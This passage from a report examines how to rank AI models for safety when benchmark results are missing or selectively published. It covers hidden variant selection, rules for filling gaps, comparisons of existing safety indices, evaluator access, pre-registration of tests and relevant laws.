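Similar variants inflate the best score less because they tend to be lucky or unlucky on the same questions. Only the luck that differs between them gives the developer extra chances, and its standard deviation is proportional to √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the average inflation is half what it would be for independent scores. If all the variants give identical answers to a fixed set of questions, testing 27 of them gives no advantage over testing one. (Identical copies do gain on Chatbot Arena, because each copy gets different voters.)

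Yang and Chen use Meta's 27 variants as a reference case. A lead must be at least 1.645 standard errors of the difference to count as supported when there is only one variant. This threshold is higher for 27 variants, but it rises less when the variants are more similar.

| Lowest correlation between variants | Lead needed with 27 variants | Equivalent number of independent variants |
|---|---|---|
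| 0.42 | 2.77 standard errors | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

These figures assume a correlation of 0.5 between each variant and the rival. The first column uses the lowest correlation between any two variants because an average could hide one unusual variant that gives the developer another real chance of a lucky score.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 395 models' answers to 28,659 questions from six benchmarks. Of 394 claims that one model beats the next in the ranking, 391 lacked statistical support even with no hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Sampling error alone leaves the order of most neighbouring models on this leaderboard unsettled.

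Hidden selection matters for the few leads that are large enough to pass the ordinary test. The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors. After allowing for errors in the estimated inputs, that lead would survive selection from eight variants if their correlation was at least 0.56, from 27 if it was at least 0.849, and from 30 if it was at least 0.86. In the public families of related models that Yang and Chen measured on the leaderboard's average score, the lowest correlation within a family ranged from 0.565 to 0.792. Those correlations make it look doubtful that the lead would survive 27 variants, but a private family could be more alike. On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors survived 27 variants with a correlation of only 0.56.

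The correlation is hard to determine even when all the variants are available. For five versions of one small model, it was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the questions from MMLU and GSM8K. It fell to 0.46 for the average of the two test scores, which gives both tests equal weight. GSM8K has far fewer questions, so it accounts for about 91% of the random variation in that average, and the variants' answers agreed less on GSM8K than on MMLU. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's subjects, instead of its individual questions, as the random sample, the correlation rose to 0.92. An analyst should calculate the correlation for the score that determines the ranking and state what kind of sampling error the calculation covers.

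The method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants in advance, so it gives no guarantee if the developer used benchmark results to build the next variant. It doesn't cover withheld tests or benchmark answers that leaked into the training data, and it tests one pair of models at a time, not the whole ranking. A real lead can fail the test, and a lead that passes is evidence that at least one of the developer's variants beats the rival, though not necessarily the published one.

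Leaderboard operators could remove some of this uncertainty. Yang and Chen suggest asking each developer to report how many candidates it tested and provide a record of how it chose them before seeing any benchmark results. The operator could then publish the curve with its assumptions, or retest the chosen model on new data so that the data used to choose the winner isn't also used to measure it.

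## Building a safety ranking from published results

Anyone who publishes a safety ranking has to decide how to treat unreported results, and developers will adapt to that decision. A rule for handling these gaps can rank today's models well and still encourage developers to withhold scores next year. We can compare rules on both accuracy and incentives using the altered version of the invented table, in which D's developer published only a flattering T1 score.

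### Five rules for an unreported result

The published scores also fit a more innocent story, in which D's developer could afford only T1 and D would have scored exactly as predicted on T2 and T3. The table below counts how many of the six pairs of models each rule puts in the wrong order under each story. The last column shows what would happen to the true D if its developer published the two hidden scores and nobody else published anything new.

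| Rule for gaps | Order | Pairs wrong if D hid bad scores | Pairs wrong if D's developer ran only T1 | D's place if it publishes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | D, B, A, C | 4 | 2 | Falls from 1st to 4th |
| Score them as zero | B, A, C, D | 1 | 3 | Rises from 4th to 1st |
| Use the additive fit's prediction | A, D, B, C | 2 | 0 | Falls from 2nd to 4th |
| Use the prediction minus 15 points | A, B, D, C | 1 | 1 | Stays 3rd |
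| Rank only models with two or more results, using predictions | A, B, C | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Moves from unranked to 4th |

Ignoring gaps does badly on both counts. It gets most pairs wrong, and it punishes D's developer for telling the truth.

Scoring gaps as zero gives developers the strongest reason to publish. It gets only one pair wrong here, but much of that accuracy is luck. The rule puts B above A because A loses 32 points for lacking a score on the easiest test, while B loses 21 for lacking one on the hardest. If D's developer published everything, D would rank first with a mean of 69, ahead of three safer models that each lack one result. These errors would disappear if every developer published every score, so the rule suits a short list of cheap tests that all developers can run. In a table as sparse as BenchPress, it would mostly rank models by how many results they have.

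Predicting missing scores is the fairest treatment of a developer with a small budget, but it lets D's developer gain 10 points by withholding scores. Subtracting a penalty from each prediction reduces that gain. With a penalty of 15 points per missing score, D's mean is 69 whether or not its developer publishes. A smaller penalty would still reward withholding scores, and a larger one would reward publishing them. But the analyst can't know the right size in advance, and the same penalty would unfairly move the small-budget developer's model from second place to third.

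Leaving D out avoids every wrong comparison but gives up half the comparisons. D's developer would probably rather be unranked than last, so this rule works only if readers can see that D is missing and why.

A score that penalizes a developer for not publishing results is no longer the best estimate of its model's safety. It makes more sense to rank models by their predicted results, show how much the ranking could change if the missing results were worse than predicted by a plausible amount, and encourage disclosure separately, for example with an openness score. An evaluator that runs the missing tests itself can avoid this tradeoff.

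### How existing rankings handle gaps

Several organisations now run the tests themselves. HELM Safety, from Stanford University, uses five tests, including HarmBench and BBQ. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests publicly available chat systems across 12 categories of hazard. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five tests of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

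Two other well-known indices mostly assess companies. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute grades nine developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models.

| Index | Who runs the tests | Who chooses the entrants | Treatment of absence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Stanford | Stanford | An untested model has no score | Behaviour |
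| AILuminate | MLCommons | MLCommons, which also takes requests from developers | An untested system has no grade | Behaviour |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | An untested model has no score | Behaviour |
| AI Safety Index | Outside groups, whose results it collects | Future of Life Institute | Each reviewer decides | Mostly practices and disclosure |
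| Foundation Model Transparency Index | It runs no tests of behaviour | The index's researchers | Silence lowers the score | Disclosure |

Gaps can appear even when one organisation gives every model the same tests. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets reproduce HELM Safety scores from May 2026 and list Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on BBQ as 0.00. BBQ questions have three possible answers, so random guessing would get about a third of them right. The zero probably means the scoring software, which requires an exact match, failed to parse Gemini's answers.

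Gemini's listed average of 0.87, level with Grok 4.3's, excludes its BBQ score of zero. Including that score would lower the average to 0.70 and drop Gemini to seventh of eight models. Mistral Large's average of 0.67 includes its BBQ score of 0.14, which is also well below chance. Without it, Mistral's average would be about 0.81, roughly level with the models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Treating suspect scores consistently would therefore change the order of the lower half of the table.

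The Center for AI Safety's dashboard averages scores from six tests, and lower is better. Alibaba's Qwen model has no result on one of them, Agent Red Teaming, which measures how often attackers can make an AI agent misbehave. Qwen's average over the other five is 56.3, just ahead of Gemini's 57.7 over all six. Qwen would fall behind Gemini if it scored above 64.5 on the missing test, as five of the seven models with a result on it did.

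The additive fit to all eight models predicts a score of about 80 for Qwen on the missing test. That would raise Qwen's average to 60.2, behind Gemini and level with DeepSeek. Qwen's listed average omits this test, which is one of the two with the worst scores overall, so Qwen benefits in the same way that D did in the original invented table.

Meta's Muse Spark has no results on any of the four benchmark collections in the sheets. The Future of Life Institute still gave Meta a D− for current harms, because that grade also covers matters such as privacy, past incidents and military use. The institute's seven reviewers choose their own weights and keep their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the missing benchmarks raised or lowered Meta's grade.

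### Behaviour, disclosure and test conditions

Only four of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators are results on safety benchmarks. Most of the others concern what companies do and publish, and one is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which five of the nine did. The institute acknowledges that limited disclosure makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. When its reviewers graded whistleblower protection, some found too little evidence to judge DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies.

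A disclosure index doesn't have this difficulty, because nondisclosure is part of what it measures. But its scores are weak evidence of how safe a model is. In the 2025 transparency scores that Stanford HAI reproduces, IBM led with 95 out of 100 and OpenAI had 35. But on HELM Safety, IBM's Granite 4.0 Small scored 0.91, below OpenAI's o3 at 0.98. The average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, which is evidence that developers became less open but doesn't show whether their models became less safe.

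Behavioural tests raise a different problem when test conditions vary between models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services apply, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, to imitate a determined attacker who downloads an open model and leaves the filters off. This is a reasonable way to compare the risks of two releases, but it doesn't compare the models alone, because the same model could score better with a company's filters than without them.

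AILuminate has a similar split between systems tested with outside safeguards and models tested without them. Stanford HAI warns that the two groups aren't directly comparable, since both the models and the conditions differ. An analyst should treat such groups as separate tests and link them only if some models have results under both conditions.

Even when models have all taken the same test, their scores may be too close together to rank them reliably. According to Stanford HAI, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety. AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, avoids ranking small differences by using five grades. Each grade is based on how often a system gives unacceptable answers compared with a reference system. The grade "Good" runs from half the reference rate to one and a half times that rate, so one system can give up to three times as many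 unacceptable answers as another and get the same grade. MLCommons also cautions that the choice of prompts and the use of automatic graders make results vary considerably, which is a good reason to prefer broad grades.

### What common testing leaves open

Running the same tests on every model removes most of the problems this report describes for those models and tests. Developers can't choose which scores to publish, every pair of models shares several tests, and differences in test difficulty no longer distort the averages, because every model has a score on every test.

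Someone still has to decide which models to include. The Future of Life Institute chose companies partly by their positions on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026, so disputes about the leaderboard could affect which companies get a safety grade. AILuminate's draft results on resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) focus on open-weight models and don't name them, in line with MLCommons' policy for unfinished benchmarks. The results show how much safeguards weaken under attack, but readers can't use them to choose a model.

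Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels:

- With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers.
- With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings.
- With white-box access, they can examine the whole model and retrain it.

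Evaluators who can use only the public version of a model may miss capabilities that its guardrails hide, and usage limits may leave them with too few answers for a reliable result. They also often have little time. Two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. As with developers' own tests, a model can appear more dangerous simply because its evaluators were able to test it more thoroughly. Comparing models on a common test therefore requires giving evaluators the same access to each model, or at least recording the access behind each score.

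Models change quickly, but strong attacks take time and money to develop, which limits how often anyone can repeat all this. The research group FAR.AI ranks safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them reliably. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers four models tested under identical conditions, far fewer than the 56 on Artificial Analysis's list. Two held, and the other two each broke for under $300. This result helps separate the stronger pair from the weaker pair, but it doesn't by itself show which of the stronger two is better.

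Some results are too dangerous to publish in full, such as the details of how a model helped with a biological weapon. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors see confidential evidence and publish a redacted summary, while company boards and in some cases regulators get the full report. They note that developers can now strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. They want auditors to set their own criteria and disclose financial ties, under terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

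To produce a ranking, one auditor would need to apply the same test to several developers' models. The auditor could then publish a broad grade for each model without revealing the prompts or answers. If separate audits used different criteria, the models would be as hard to compare as they are using separate safety reports.

### Choosing which tests to run next

An evaluator with a limited budget should first connect any groups of models that can't be compared using the published results. In the earlier split table, A and B took only T2, and C and D took only T1, so running B on T1 would connect the two groups. Connecting k separate groups takes at least k − 1 new results if each result comes from giving one more model an existing test.

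A second link is often worth the money. If each score has an independent error with a variance of 4, the difference between A and C has a variance of 16 after B takes T1. If C then takes T2, the variance falls to 7. The second result can also be used to check the first.

Once the models are connected, the best results to add are those that could change an order people care about. In the altered table, D's two unseen scores are the obvious candidates, because a shortfall of 3 points would put D below B. The next table shows the effect of filling different cells with their true scores. The evaluator can calculate the two variance columns, which assume the same error variance of 4, before running any new evaluations.

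| Result added | Variance of D's gap from B | Variance of D's gap from C | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 7.3 | A, D, B, C |
| A on T1, B on T3 or C on T2 | 6.9 | 6.9 | A, D, B, C |
| D on T2 | 4.0 | 5.2 | A, B, then C and D tied |
| D on T3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | A, B, C, D |
| D on T2 and T3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | A, B, C, D |

Each of the five missing scores would raise coverage by the same amount, but any one of the first three would barely improve our knowledge of D. Running D on T3 corrects the whole order, and also running it on T2 makes the estimate more secure. A's missing T1 score matters less once D has both scores. A then leads B by an average of 7 points over three tests, so A's T1 score would have to be 21 points lower than predicted for A to lose first place.

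The evaluator should also consider cost. If T3 were ten times as expensive as T2, it could make sense to run D on T2 first and compare the result with the predicted 79. A score near 79 would support D's second place, while the true score of 64 would justify paying for T3.

Smola recommends facility location for choosing tests that best predict other tests. This method takes each test's highest correlation with any test in the chosen set, adds these up, and looks for the set with the largest total. Suppose three chemistry tests correlate at 0.9 with one another and a truthfulness test correlates with none of them. Choosing one chemistry test gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, while choosing the truthfulness test gives 1. After the first chemistry test, a second would add only 0.1 and the truthfulness test would add 1, so the truthfulness test comes next.

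On 11 tables of real scores, this method was never significantly worse at predicting new models' missing scores than the three simple baselines or two methods based on information theory. It should help an evaluator avoid running near-duplicate tests. But it would choose a safety test that correlates with little else only after covering every larger group of capability tests. An evaluator building a safety ranking should therefore first decide which kinds of safety to cover, and use a method like this only to choose among similar tests.

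### Registering tests before running them

A public register would show when results had been withheld. Before running a test, the developer would record the model and its settings, the version of the test, the scoring rule and a date for publishing the result. If D's developer had registered all three tests, the analyst could ask whether T2 and T3 had been run, then code each as "run but unpublished" or "registered and not run". The analyst would also know what share of the planned results was missing, which the Copas–Jackson bound requires.

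The infrastructure for this is incomplete. The reporting format by Reuel and colleagues records what appears in published documents. It leaves pre-test commitments to separate registration systems, because asking evaluators for information that isn't in those documents could discourage them from using the format.

Registration would also be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A clinical trial needs patients, doctors and months of work, so it is hard to run one in secret first. A developer can run many public benchmarks privately in an afternoon, then register only those on which its model did well. Developers also test models repeatedly during training, and registering every test would make the important results hard to find. A practical rule would require developers to register tests of the version they intend to release and disclose any earlier runs of the same tests.

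Keeping test questions private would close much of the remaining gap. AILuminate reserves 12,000 private prompts in each language for its official test and releases another 12,000 for practice. A developer could still estimate its grade from the practice set, but it couldn't see the official result before committing to publish it. The organisation running the test would have to require that commitment and name any developers that withdrew.

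### What the law requires

Current laws mostly require developers to disclose their methods and incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes three state laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks and incident reports from January 2027, when a similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither summary describes a requirement for all developers to run a common set of tests.

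Companies' published safety frameworks could help an analyst classify missing results. If a company commits in its framework to a named test but omits it from the release report, the analyst has a documented reason to ask for the result. Audits could help more if auditors listed the tests they saw, though two audits may cover different tests.

The European Union comes closer to common testing. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues say it doesn't define that word in practical terms. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The Commission could use that power to give several models the same tests, but the power doesn't oblige it to test every model.

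*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, with power to block dangerous models. Such a regulator could require common tests, but none of the proposals is law yet.

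### Publishing an unsettled ranking

Until common tests exist, a ranking should show how much evidence supports each place. For the altered table, the analyst could publish the following, assuming that D's unseen scores are 0 to 18 points lower than predicted and that the other models' unseen scores match their predictions.

| Model | Published results | Possible places | Results that would settle it |
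|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | 1st | None needed |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2nd or 3rd | D on T2 and T3 |
| C | 2 of 3 | 3rd or 4th | D on T2 and T3 |
| D | 1 of 3 | 2nd to 4th | D on T2 and T3 |

The results establish that A is safer than B, C, and D, and that B is safer than C. This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs are ranked and others aren't. It keeps B ranked above C while leaving open how D compares with either.

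Tiers are easier to read but can lose that information. Since D can't be separated from B or C, a simple rule would put all three in one tier and hide B's lead over C. Tiers also create sharp boundaries. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 in the AI Safety Index appears as a C in the grade table and a C+ in the text. A ranking with tiers should therefore include the scores and their ranges.

The ranks above account for D's missing scores but not for random error, because the invented scores have none. If each score had an error variance of 4, A's 4-point lead over B would be only 1.7 standard errors, and a cautious analyst would not rank that pair either. A published ranking should place one model above another only if its lead holds throughout the plausible range of missing scores and is larger than random error can easily explain.

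A ranking should list a model as "not ranked" when no shared tests connect it to the others, or when its range of possible ranks covers every place. In the AI Index's safety table, that would apply to at least five of the seven models. Unranked models should still appear on the main list, with the reason given.

Each entry also needs a date and an exact model version. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and the same should apply to ranks. If D's developer changes the model's safeguards, the old T1 score no longer describes the system in use, and D should go back to "not ranked" until someone tests it again.
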